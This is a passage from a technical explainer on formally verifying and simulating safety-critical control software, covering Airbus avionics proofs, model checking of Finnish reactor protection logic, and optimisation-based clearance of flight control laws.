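Airbus has used such proofs since 2002, with a tool called Caveat, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. The proofs replace unit tests, in which engineers run each small function on chosen inputs. Engineers write each function's contract during detailed design. Once the function is written in C, Caveat tries to prove that it meets the contract, but often needs an engineer's help to finish. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) reports that Airbus obtained certification credit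 for formal methods on A380 software, meaning that the regulator accepted them as part of the required evidence. The method also covers parts of the software of the A350 and the A400M, a military transport, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013).

Each of these proofs covers a single function. If one function calls another and uses the result incorrectly, both can satisfy their contracts while the program is wrong. Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs for groups of functions to catch such mistakes, but knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

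Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the code changes. They give no figure for Airbus, but they do for an experiment at Dassault, which makes business jets. Engineers there checked a few hundred properties of flight control code. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of them, and deductive proof handled the rest. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and brought no gain on the first release, but it saved about a person-month of manual checking on every later one.

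It is harder to tell how much Airbus relies on these methods today. AbsInt says Airbus still uses Astrée for several aircraft series, but does not say how much of the code the tool covers. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, one of whom worked at Airbus, published their account of unit proof in 2013.

### What DO-178C allows a proof to replace

In DO-178, system requirements lead to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements for individual functions, then to source code and finally to the executable program. Engineers verify each step against the one before. The 1992 version, DO-178B, relied on tests to verify the executable, so Airbus had to persuade regulators to accept unit proof as an alternative. DO-178C, released in December 2011, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that allows proofs to replace some tests.

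Testers normally measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code their tests have executed. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other activities.

| What engineers must show | How Airbus shows it for unit proofs |
|---|---|
| Every requirement is proved, and every assumption is justified | The tool proves each property, and engineers verify each assumption |
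| The requirements specify an output for every input condition | The tool checks that the contract covers all inputs, and engineers review it |
| Outputs depend only on the inputs they should depend on | The tool extracts the data flow from the code, and an engineer checks it against the design |
| No code lacks a requirement | The proofs cover all code that can run, and a reviewer looks for code that can't |

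For the second activity, engineers can check that the stated cases cover all inputs without overlapping, but Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. A contract for the gain code could cover every airspeed and still omit altitude if nobody realised the gain should depend on it.

Airbus still tests the assembled program against its high-level requirements, because these are written in ordinary language. These tests also cover timing and the hardware. Souyris and colleagues expect that DO-178 will always require running the software on the real computer. They also want to keep many tests because a new aircraft usually has a new computer, and software tests help to find the computer's defects.

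The proofs also apply to source code, but the aircraft runs the binary compiled from it. Engineers have to show that the compiler preserved what they proved, either by examining its output or by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct. The proof tool could also contain mistakes. Airbus qualified Caveat by showing that it gave the expected results on a set of representative cases, so trust in its proofs depends partly on testing.

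### Carrying a stability proof into code

A contract can also state that a control loop is stable, but engineers must first turn the continuous equations into steps. The worked loop's tracking error obeys e' = −4e + d, where the disturbance d stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Euler's method assumes that the rate of change at the start of each interval lasts until the next one. Over 0.1 seconds the error then changes by 0.1(−4e + d), which gives

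e_next = 0.6e + 0.1d

This is the loop that abstract interpretation confined to ±0.2. The stability proof suggests a tighter invariant, |e| ≤ 0.125. If e starts a step inside that band, then

|e_next| ≤ 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125

so it ends the step inside the band too. The same condition serves as precondition and postcondition, and a prover can check it at once.

For an interval of h seconds, Euler's method multiplies the error by 1 − 4h at each step. This predicts that the loop becomes unstable when h exceeds 0.5. But the plant keeps moving between samples, and its rate of change does not stay constant. If the controller holds its command and the target stays at zero, solving the plant's equation exactly (for a disturbance that is constant over the interval) gives

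x_next = (5 − 4 exp(h))x + (exp(h) − 1)d

In the exact version, the factor in front of x reaches −1 when exp(h) is 1.5, or h is about 0.405 seconds. At an interval of 0.45 seconds, the Euler version shrinks the error by 20 percent at each step, while the exact version makes it grow by 27 percent. A prover would accept a stability proof for the Euler version even though the real loop would be unstable. At 0.1 seconds the difference is harmless, because the exact factor is 0.579 instead of 0.6 and the band of ±0.125 is still an invariant.

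Neither equation appears in the controller's program, which only computes the command u = −x + r' − 4e. The airframe then responds to that command. To prove the invariant from the code, engineers have to add the plant's equation as an annotation, which the prover treats as an assumption.

Rounding breaks the tight invariant. If it shifts the command by up to ε, it acts like a slightly larger disturbance, and the band of ±0.125 is too narrow to allow for it. Widening the band to ±(0.125 + 0.25ε) restores the proof, so a rounding error of 0.001 adds only 0.00025 to each side. In a program with thousands of operations, ε is hard to find. Airbus has worked with Fluctuat, an analyser that computes how far a program's results can drift from those of exact arithmetic and helps engineers find which operations cause the drift.

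### Ellipsoidal invariants

Ranges are often too crude for controllers with several interacting variables. Suppose that a filter updates two numbers at each step:

x_next = 0.6x − 0.6y, and y_next = 0.6x + 0.6y

If x and y both start between −1 and 1, a tool that tracks only their ranges calculates that x_next could reach 1.2. The box grows by 20 percent at every step, so the tool never finds an invariant. The filter is still stable, because x_next² + y_next² = 0.72(x² + y²), which means the point (x, y) spirals inwards. A point that starts inside a circle centred on the origin therefore stays inside it, so the circle is an invariant.

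To analyze the code of most controllers, we need an invariant shaped like an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables. By Lyapunov's theory, a linear system that repeats x = Ax is stable exactly when it has an invariant ellipsoid. The ellipsoid marks a level of the Lyapunov function, so a stability proof already contains the invariant that the code analysis needs. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (Alegre, Feron and Pande, 2009) starts from this link between programs and control theory.

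Their method tracks an ellipsoid through the code one assignment at a time. A matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape, and the assignment x = Ax changes P to APAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. In the filter above, P is the identity matrix for the unit circle, and the assignment multiplies it by 0.72. For a real controller, the right P is not obvious, and running the loop until the shape settles does not find it, so the tool solves a matrix equation. The researchers analysed the controller without the plant and ignored rounding.

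*Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (Pakmehr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to the controller of a small jet engine. Control engineers enter the stability proof in the design diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into C with the invariants as annotations. Analysis tools then check the annotations against the code.

The researchers changed the original controller to fit the method. Part of its feedback arrived one sample late, and the available software could not solve the resulting equations, so they removed the delay. In the most complicated mode, they also replaced the safety limits on fuel flow with a simple bound on the output. The gains vary with the speed of the engine's high-pressure shaft, and the researchers covered all speeds from 85 to 106 percent by enclosing the varying numbers between four extreme cases. This step of the proof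 relied on inspecting plots to check that no numbers fell outside. The proof covers only the altered controller, though simulations showed no noticeable loss of performance from removing the delay.

### Machine-checked control theory

Engineers can also make mistakes in the stability proof itself, which is usually pages of algebra done by hand. *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft* (Jasim and Veres, 2022) uses a proof assistant called Isabelle to check the theory behind the attitude controller of a four-rotor drone. A user breaks the argument into small steps, and Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from the previous ones. The framework covers the mathematics of the control law, but the code, rounding and sensor errors have to be checked with other methods.

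The main theorem appears in an earlier version of the work, *Verification Framework for Control System Functionality of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jasim and Veres, 2020). According to the theorem, the Lyapunov function always decreases and the tracking error goes to zero, provided that the disturbances and the error in the controller's estimate of the drone's inertia stay within limits.

As printed, however, the theorem also assumes "∀E. E ≠ 0", meaning that every possible error is non-zero. This assumption is false, because zero is a possible error, and anything follows from a false assumption. The theorem would therefore hold even for a drone that crashes. The researchers presumably meant only that the current error is non-zero.

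The conclusion also looks too strong. Close to the target, the controller's correction for disturbances shrinks in proportion to the error. A steady disturbance that the controller has misjudged should therefore hold the drone slightly off target, just as a constant disturbance holds the worked loop at 0.125. The natural result would be an ultimate bound, meaning a limit that the error eventually stays within. A completed Isabelle proof does make it certain that the theorem is valid, as Jasim and Veres write, but someone still has to read the theorem and check that its assumptions can all hold at once.

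Jasim and Veres also proposed running a second, fully automatic prover on board to check during flight whether the Lyapunov function is still decreasing. They tried this in simulation.

### Requirements and assumptions about the airframe

Writing down the right properties can take longer than proving them. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) used model checking, an automatic search through a model's possible behaviours, to study the autopilot in a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner. The autopilot had no written requirements, so the team assembled some from federal regulations and pilot training manuals for the Boeing 737. They started with 88 requirements and ended with 20 properties precise enough to try to prove.

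One requirement was that the autopilot be capable of climbing at a defined rate, "limited by minimum and maximum engine performance and airspeeds". This could mean that the autopilot must limit the climb to what the engines can deliver, or that it only has to obey commands already within those limits. The team had to ask an aerospace engineer, and chose the first reading.

They then had to express "climbing" in terms of the model's signals. They proved, roughly, that if the aircraft's path is less steep than commanded, the autopilot raises its pitch command. Whether the aircraft then climbs depends on the airframe and the inner control loops. After consulting experts, the team assumed that it would. Twelve of the 20 properties needed assumptions of this kind. Ice on the wings could make such an assumption false without affecting the proof.

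The first attempts exposed real faults in the model. Some components sent commands while switched off, and the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes. After repairs, the team proved at least 16 of the properties. The rest referred to functions that the model lacked, such as spoilers.

The study took about three person-months. Running the proofs took 0.2 of a person-month, and most of the rest was spent preparing the model, working out what the requirements meant and stating the assumptions about the aircraft. Automation has made proving quick, but it has sped up the other tasks much less.

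Those tasks may also matter more for safety. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a fatality to software that failed to implement its requirements, and that the errors found in service tend to be in the requirements. If so, proofs about airliner code have mostly made an already reliable step cheaper and more thorough, while the more dangerous mistakes happen earlier, when people write the requirements.

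## What can formal methods prove about reactor protection systems?

A reactor protection system mostly compares measurements with limits and combines the yes-or-no results, so engineers can often check its logic completely. They use *model checking*, in which a tool searches every state that a model of the logic can reach. The tool either proves that a property holds in all of those states or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. Since 2008 this method has revealed dozens of errors in Finnish reactor systems, mostly in designs that had already been through conventional checks. The proofs cover only the logic, so they do not show that the reactor will behave as its designers expect.

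### A small shutdown logic

Suppose that three sensors measure coolant pressure, and each sends a signal while the pressure is above a limit. The logic takes a vote, which is on when at least two of the three signals are on. One faulty sensor can then neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A memory element keeps the trip signal on after the pressure falls, until an operator presses a reset button. On each cycle of the program, the designer's first version follows these rules:

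- If the operator is pressing reset, turn the trip off.
- Otherwise, if the vote has just changed from off to on, turn the trip on.
- Otherwise, leave the trip as it was.

The state of this logic consists of the vote and the trip, each on or off, and both start off. The main requirement is that the trip is on whenever the vote is on. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is

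G (vote → trip)

G means "in every state", and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second".

The tool starts from the initial state and tries every input. If the operator presses reset in the same cycle that the vote turns on, the first rule applies and the trip stays off. This breaks the property, so the tool returns that one-step sequence as a counterexample. On the next cycle the vote is already on, so it can't change from off to on, and the reactor keeps running however long the pressure stays high. A tester pressing reset at random would rarely hit the cycle in which the vote turns on.

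In the corrected version, the trip is on whenever the vote is on, and reset works only when the vote is off. The whole search now fits in a table:

| State now | Next state if the vote is on | If the vote is off, without reset | If the vote is off, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote off, trip off | Vote on, trip on | Vote off, trip off | Vote off, trip off |
| Vote on, trip on | Vote on, trip on | Vote off, trip on | Vote off, trip off |
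| Vote off, trip on | Vote on, trip on | Vote off, trip on | Vote off, trip off |

Every next state appears in the left column, so the logic can never leave these three states. The dangerous state, with the vote on and the trip off, is not one of them. The property therefore holds for every sequence of inputs, however long.

The logic should also not trip without a reason. Engineers can write this as

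G (trip → O vote)

where O means "now or at some earlier time". The corrected logic satisfies this property only if its memory element starts off. If the element is on by default when the computer starts, the first state already breaks the property. Default values cause real errors of this kind. In a logic of 24 blocks that appears in Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control), a memory element that started on blocked a trip that the plant needed.

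The second property also has a weakness. Once the vote has been on, "O vote" stays true forever, so a spurious trip a year later would pass the check. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) gives a stricter version, which requires a new cause to have occurred since the last response ended.

Each additional on-off signal can double the number of states, and 62 signals allow about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Tools avoid listing every state by describing many states with one formula. For example, the formula "the trip is on or the vote is off" describes the three states in the table, and adding a hundred signals that didn't affect it wouldn't make it any longer. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Among the industrial models that Pakonen and colleagues timed, one with 3.1 ×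 10⁵⁹ states took less than two seconds, while another with 1.8 × 10²⁰ took over a minute.

When a full search takes too long, engineers can use *bounded* model checking, which covers only sequences up to a chosen length. It is good at finding errors, but it can miss errors that appear only in longer sequences.

### The Finnish projects

Most of the published experience comes from VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre. Suppliers of reactor systems usually specify the logic in diagrams of *function blocks*, which are small units such as voters, timers and memory elements, connected output to input. VTT's analysts rebuild these diagrams as a model and write the properties by hand from the requirement documents. NuSMV, an open-source tool, then does the search.

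The first customer was the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, which commissioned checks on Olkiluoto 3, a large reactor then under construction. VTT examined selected functions of the protection system and the separate logic that decides which command reaches a valve or pump when several systems send different ones. It also combined both in one model to check that they work together. *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) quotes STUK's view that model checking finds defects that tests may be unable to reach in practice, because testers can try only some combinations of signals and timing.

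At Loviisa, the utility Fortum replaced the analogue systems of two reactors from 1977 and 1980 with digital ones. VTT's findings led to changes in the reactor trip system and the power control system. For Hanhikivi 1, then at the planning stage, VTT checked diagrams of the safety functions before any supplier had designed the systems, when corrections are cheapest.

By 2020 these projects had found 66 confirmed design issues (Pakonen, *Model-checking I&C logics*, 2021). An issue means that the logic breaks a stated requirement in some scenario, however unlikely. Twenty of the 66 depended on events happening within milliseconds of each other, and 18 on an operator doing the wrong thing or acting at the wrong moment. In five cases the logic froze permanently in one output state. *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that about two-thirds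 of the faulty logics contained a memory element, and the same share contained a delay. Both make the output depend on past inputs, which is hard for a reviewer to follow on a diagram.

Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman studied the 57 issues that VTT had found by 2019. Of these, 21 (37 percent) could have led to *spurious actuation*, in which a safety system acts when the plant does not need it. In 16 of them, the command appeared without a valid cause, and in the other five it started correctly but stayed on too long. Spurious commands can be dangerous because one safety system may obstruct another, for example by closing a valve that the other needs open. Testing can miss these commands because testers tend to check that a system acts when it should, and there are far more situations in which it should do nothing.

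The 37 percent probably overstates how common such errors are in new designs. Most of the logics had already been verified by other methods, which are better at finding failures to act than spurious commands, so spurious commands made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The number of issues also doesn't show how much safer the plants became. According to the study, some issues may be purely theoretical, because VTT examined systems separately from the plant and the safeguards around them. VTT assessed the possible consequences as ranging from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. The changes at Loviisa are better evidence that the method is useful, since redesigning a reactor system is expensive and major changes to safety systems need the regulator's approval.

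*Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* (2025) reports several more issues from the renewal of two older reactors, including contradictory commands and frozen logic, but gives no count. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts VTT's total at over a hundred issues, though this includes railway projects as well as nuclear ones.

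### A set point of zero

NuSMV took 126 seconds to find one of the published issues, an error in a logic of 73 blocks with 4.57 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. Listing all those states at a billion per second would take about 145 years.

The logic controls a safety actuator. A selector block picks a measurement from four redundant sensors. When someone switches the control mode on, a memory block stores the current measurement as the set point, and the controller then acts to keep the measurement at that value. Each signal also carries a bit that marks it as valid or faulty. If too many sensors are faulty, the selector outputs a default value, which the designers had left at zero.

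The analyst wanted to prove that, if a valid measurement is never zero, the controller never uses zero as its set point. The counterexample takes two steps:

1. The system starts up while the sensor signals are still invalid, so the selector outputs zero.
2. The signals become valid in the same cycle as the control mode switches on. The memory block stores the value from the previous cycle, which is zero, and keeps it for as long as the mode stays on.

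The real measurement is almost certainly above zero, so the controller sends a "close" command to lower it. No sensor is faulty any more, and nothing marks the set point as wrong.

To produce the spurious command, a test would need a restart with invalid measurements, followed by two unrelated events in one cycle. An engineer would have to know how two of the 73 blocks treat invalid signals to design that test deliberately. The analyst did not know this in advance either, and was not looking for a spurious command.

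The model contained only a crude substitute for the controller's arithmetic, so the analyst had to reason separately that a real controller with a set point of zero would also close the valve. Even a successful check would have shown only that the set point was sensible. A stability proof is needed to show how closely the measurement then follows the set point.

### Hardware faults and delays

All 57 issues were design errors that appear when the hardware works perfectly, but safety systems must also tolerate hardware faults. The protection system of the EPR, the type of reactor at Olkiluoto 3, has four divisions in separate buildings, each with its own sensors and computers. The divisions exchange their results and vote on them, so the system should still work if one division fails.

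To check this, Pakonen and colleagues let every signal from one division take any value at any time, with or without a fault mark. This covers a broken sensor, a failed power supply and an overheated computer whose outputs fail in different directions. Because the four divisions are identical, they only need to let one fail and examine the voting in one of the others.

The added faults made the state spaces much larger but hardly slowed the checking. In the largest of 13 industrial models, the number of states rose from 8.9 × 10⁴⁵ to 3.1 × 10⁵⁹, while the average time to check one group of properties rose from 1.4 to 1.9 seconds. The biggest increase in checking time for any model was about 16 seconds. An earlier attempt, which gave each processor and communication link its own ways of failing, had taken far too long on realistic designs.

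Message delays make model checking harder. The computers in different divisions do not run in step, so a message may arrive a few cycles late. *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking* (Pakonen and Buzhinsky, 2019) added such delays to a partly invented version of the EPR's protection system. Without delays, a full search took a few seconds, or up to 38 seconds with a hardware fault. With delays, none of the full searches finished within eight hours. A bounded search took about two minutes, but it covered only the first 20 steps.

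All the divisions share the same logic, so the four-way vote does not protect against a mistake in it. Checking the design is therefore most valuable for finding such mistakes.

### Airbus's trials on flight controls

Airbus already used abstract interpretation and deductive proof on its code when it tried model checking on the designs from which it generates that code. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, by Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, reports that the tool completed the analysis in eight of 12 experiments on an A340 flight control computer. It handled on-off logic on a single computer without trouble. Three of the four failures involved complicated numerical calculations, and the fourth involved several computers running at different rates.

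A protection system usually only checks whether a measurement is above or below its limit. An analyst can then replace the whole range of pressures with two values, one on each side of the limit, without losing relevant information. A flight control law multiplies the measurement by a gain and adds the result to others, so every value may give a different command. Just two 16-bit measurements have over four billion combinations, and multiplication makes it hard to describe many of them with one short formula.

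Timers add states even when the rest of the logic is simple. A ten-second timer in a program that runs every ten milliseconds counts to 1,000, which multiplies the number of states about as much as ten on-off signals would. Two such timers, running independently, have a million combinations of values. An error that appears only after a timer like this runs out is 1,000 steps from the start, so a short bounded search would miss it.

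Airbus had this problem with the A380's ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing so that the wheels can brake. They must not extend in flight. A laboratory test revealed a flaw in an early design that the first round of simulated tests had missed. The engineers wanted to know whether model checking would have found it sooner.

The tool found a memory element that did not reset properly after certain pilot actions on an unusual flight path. The counterexamples were 50 to 160 cycles long, and each took minutes to hours to produce. They showed two ways the flaw could appear, and the laboratory test had found only one of them.

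The first attempts to verify the corrected design did not finish because of the timers. The engineers proved some intermediate facts separately and gave them to the tool as assumptions. With these, the proof took about 48 hours on a Pentium 4. They also assumed that no sensor fails and that all the wheels turn at the same speed or stand still, although wheels can turn at different speeds on a real landing.

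The team also had to define "flying". The program has its own variable for whether the aircraft is on the ground, but if the engineers had used it in the property, the design would have passed automatically, even if the program had mistaken flight for landing. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the flight simulator gives the aircraft's true position.

Model checking did less well on 135 detailed requirements for the flight controls of the A400M transport. It took two to three times as long as simulated tests and was no better at finding errors. Many of these requirements nearly repeated the design, so a mistake in one was likely to be in the other. Bochot and colleagues concluded that model checking was worth using on a few critical functions but was not ready for wider use.

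Tools have improved since. According to Pakonen's thesis, methods that handle real numbers and methods that split a system into parts have found errors in nuclear logics that VTT had thought too complex to check. This narrows the gap between the two industries, but it does not show that a complete flight control law can now be verified.

### From the diagram to the plant

VTT checks the diagrams, not the program engineers generate from them, so it would miss an error in the code of a single block. Nuclear engineers have also analysed protection software more directly. In the early 1990s, engineers successfully inspected the software of the shutdown computers at Darlington in Ontario using mathematical methods, although the work took great effort and they had few tools. In Britain, engineers combined testing with static analysis, which examines code without running it, for the primary protection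 software of Sizewell B. More recently, the US company Galois built HARDENS, a demonstration reactor trip system, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Analysts have to think of each property themselves. Checking gives no sign that a property is missing, whereas an incorrect property often produces an odd counterexample that leads someone to correct it. Specifications seldom state that a system must not send "open" and "close" commands at the same time, because it seems too obvious to write down. At Loviisa, some requirements for the old analogue equipment may have existed only as logic diagrams. Those requirements also did not cover matters specific to computers, such as invalid signals and values at start-up.

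The models also leave out the plant, so their inputs can change in ways no reactor could produce. In one of Pakonen's examples, a safety function should start when a measurement falls below 10 and stop when it falls below 8. In the counterexample, the measurement drops past both limits within a single cycle, and the function never starts. Such physically unlikely inputs contributed to 14 of the 66 issues. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether such a case matters. Adding a model of the plant would exclude some of these cases, but it might also exclude a real accident the modeller had not foreseen.

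A proof that two high readings always produce a trip does not show that the limit is low enough to protect the fuel, or that the rods will fall in time. Engineers use accident simulations to check both. At LaSalle, for example, the automatic shutdown worked, and checking its logic would not have revealed the error in the stability calculation.

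## How much can simulation show, and how many runs does it take?

One failed simulation run is enough to show that a design breaks a requirement, at least in the model. Successful runs can't prove that the design always meets the requirement, but they can support a statistical claim, and stronger claims take more runs. Engineers need 59 random runs without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that a reactor stays within a limit in at least 95 percent of simulated accidents. To claim with the same confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Both figures hold only if the simulator matches the real plant and the tested cases include the ones that matter.

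### From the desktop to the iron bird

Flight control engineers simulate the same aircraft in several ways, and *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual order. First, engineers run a model of everything on a desktop computer. Next, a pilot flies the model in real time. Then they use an *iron bird*, a rig that contains real aircraft hardware, such as actuators, while a computer calculates how the airframe would move. Engineers call this arrangement *hardware in the loop*. They use the results to convince the authorities that the aircraft is ready for flight tests.

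Each stage costs much more than the one before, so it is better to find weak spots in desktop simulations. Real hardware also runs only in real time. Three thousand 15-second manoeuvres would occupy an iron bird for more than 12 hours, even with no pause between them, while desktop runs can be spread over many computers. The later stages are still necessary because they include things the model leaves out. The A380's spoiler flaw, for instance, was found in a laboratory test.

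### Turning a requirement into a pass or fail

Take the pitch law δ = K₁e − K₂q, with K₁ = 4 and K₂ = 2. Suppose that each unit of command accelerates the nose by 1 degree per second squared at normal speed. At low speed, where the elevator is weaker, the figure is half that. Engineers simulate two events. In one, the pilot commands five degrees nose-up, and in the other, a gust suddenly starts the nose rotating at 2 degrees per second. They then compare three measurements with their limits:

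| Measurement | Limit | Normal speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot past the five-degree target | 1° | 0.8° | 1.5° (fail) |
| Settling time, until the error stays below 0.5° | 4 s | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Largest error after the gust | 1° | 0.55° | 0.9° |

The low-speed loop is stable and settles in time, but it swings too far past the target because the damping term has also lost half its effect. Engineers could correct this by raising the gains at low speed.

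A computer can make these comparisons after every run. In *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) write the requirements in temporal logic, much as the reactor analysts do for model checking. For example, if x must always stay below 2, 2 − x must be positive throughout the run. Each run gets the label 1 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't. The method needs only a simulator that produces a result, not equations for the plant.

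*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System for High Altitude* (Weiser, 2025) applies tests of this kind to HAP-ALPHA, a solar-powered drone that the German Aerospace Center is developing. The tests cover commands, gusts and faults such as a stuck rudder, and most are run at several speeds and altitudes. When the controller is switched on, for example, the pitch error must be less than 0.2 degrees, with no overshoot. The whole set takes about two hours on a 16-core computer, so the developers can repeat it after every significant change.

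About 4 percent of the tests failed, several of them because the test criteria were wrong. In those tests, the drone missed its target because its envelope protection, which keeps it away from dangerous speeds and angles, had activated as intended. Weiser improved the criteria. Other failures were real, because some gusts pushed the drone past its limits faster than full movement of the control surfaces could bring it back.

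The tests executed every branch of the control software, partly because Weiser had added faults and extreme winds to reach code that ordinary flight never uses. Branch coverage is a useful check on the tests, but full coverage doesn't mean they covered every behaviour. The pitch law above has no branches, so one run at normal speed would execute all of it but miss the overshoot at low speed.

### Clearing a fighter across its flight envelope

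The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack in which an aircraft may fly. To *clear* a flight control law, engineers have to show that it is safe throughout the envelope, or find the parts that pilots must avoid. This search is huge for a fighter because its mass, balance and inertia change with the weapons it carries, its sensors have errors, and engineers know the aerodynamic forces only within bounds. From 1999 to 2002, a project of the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR) compared ways of doing the search on computer models of fighters.

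Engineers traditionally test a control system on a grid of flight conditions spaced at regular intervals. At each condition, they try every combination of the highest and lowest values of the uncertain quantities. Varga, in *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, combined eight pairs of speed and altitude with 51 angles of attack, for a total of 408 conditions. Five uncertain quantities give 2⁵ = 32 combinations at each condition, or 13,056 calculations in all, and 15 would require over 13 million.

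Varga analysed linear stability, which is simpler than simulating a flight but poses the same search problem. Varga checked whether a control loop kept a required margin from instability, roughly 4.5 dB of gain or 35 degrees of phase, and compared the grid with *optimisers*, programs that use the results so far to choose the next combination and move towards smaller margins.

For a loop that rolls the aircraft, the grid took about seven hours with six uncertain quantities. One optimiser took a little over six hours and found almost the same unsafe conditions. When Varga let all 15 quantities vary, the optimiser took about 15 hours and found many more unsafe conditions, while the grid would have taken about five months. Engineers who varied only the six quantities, which were supposed to be the most relevant, would have cleared conditions that were unsafe.

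Optimisers can also do worse than a grid. One of Varga's criteria measured the risk of oscillations in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The optimiser used the slope of the result to guide its search, but numerical errors made the slope unreliable, so its results were somewhat poorer than the grid's. A slower optimiser that didn't use slopes did best on the pitch axis.

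Ten specialists from the manufacturers reviewed the project's five new methods. According to Selier and colleagues, they considered optimisation the most promising because it works with almost any criterion a computer can calculate, including the results of a full simulation. This matters most for airliners, whose makers rely more on nonlinear analysis than fighter makers do. Engineers who compared the grid with another method also found that it didn't always identify the worst case. Lowenberg and Jones traced how the aircraft's steady states changed as its parameters varied, and found a worse combination than the project's conventional analysis had.

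### What grid, random and optimised searches found

A follow-up to the GARTEUR project compared the methods on simulated manoeuvres. In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén tested a limiter meant to stop a fighter from pulling up too hard. In each 15-second run, the simulated pilot moved the stick forwards, backwards and sideways in a sequence that Saab had devised to provoke a loss of control. Forssell and Hydén recorded the largest angle of attack and looked for the conditions that made it largest.

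| Search | Quantities varied | Runs | Largest angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 (speed and altitude) | 30 | 22.5° |
| Simulated annealing | 2 | 317 | 22.9° |
| Grid | 7 | 2,160 | 30.1° |
| Genetic algorithm | 7 | 737 | 33.3° |
| Simulated annealing | 7 | 392 | 33.2° |
| Simulated annealing | 16 | 716 | 38.0° |

The genetic algorithm keeps the worst cases found so far and combines them to make new ones. Simulated annealing starts with large random jumps and gradually makes them smaller. With seven quantities, both found a worse case than the grid did, in far fewer runs. That case lay between the grid's points, near Mach 0.44 and 2,200 metres.

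Searching over 16 quantities instead of 7 made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Most of that difference came from errors in the measured Mach number, which the smaller search had left out. A grid with only the extreme values of the added uncertainties would have needed almost half a million runs, which would have taken nearly four months at the speed of the earlier runs, while the optimiser finished in under four hours.

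In a *Monte Carlo* simulation, the computer draws the uncertain quantities at random, so the share of failed runs estimates the probability of failure. The number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many quantities vary. But random runs rarely combine several extreme values. Suppose a loop fails only when five independent quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. That happens on average once in 100,000 runs, and 3,000 runs have only a 3 percent chance of including it. An optimiser can often find such a failure in a few hundred runs if the result worsens gradually as the quantities approach those values. If the failure appears abruptly, the optimiser has no trend to follow and may do no better than random sampling.

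Weiser used both methods on the solar drone. An optimiser varied the gusts, the flight condition and the aerodynamic uncertainties, and found cases that pushed three of six safety measures past their limits. The worst gust loaded the wings to 2.39 times the drone's weight, against a limit of 2. Weiser then ran four sets of 3,000 random simulations, three with the worst aerodynamic values from the search and one with the normal values. None of the 12,000 runs was worse than the optimiser's worst cases, which is good evidence that the search had not missed a common failure.

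In the random runs, the excessive load was about equally likely with all four sets of aerodynamic values, so the gust and the flight condition caused it, and retuning the controller would probably not help. Weiser recommends flying the drone only when gusts are weaker. Every run included a severe gust, so the probabilities are per severe gust, not per flight hour.

Optimisers can search for dangerous pilot inputs as well as dangerous values of the aircraft's uncertain parameters. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite varied the stick movements and the uncertain parameters together, instead of fixing the manoeuvre in advance. This further increases the number of possibilities. Piprek, Dias and Schwalb (2022), at Airbus Defence and Space, proposed handling the increase by running several optimisations in parallel on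 a computing cluster.

### What happens between the runs

Airbus mainly used grids and Monte Carlo runs when it joined COFCLUO, a later European project on clearing airliner control laws. It wanted to find worst cases faster, or to clear continuous regions of the flight envelope rather than only separate points, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results.

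The project developed two kinds of method. The first could prove a whole region safe, but it needed a simplified model of the aircraft, and a failed proof didn't mean the region was unsafe. The second ran optimisers on the full model. If an optimiser found a violation, the region contained an unsafe point. If it found none, engineers could be certain the region was safe only if the optimiser had found the region's worst case, which it usually can't guarantee. Together, the two kinds of method can bound the answer from both sides, as the proved regions of attraction and the random simulations did for the F/A-18.

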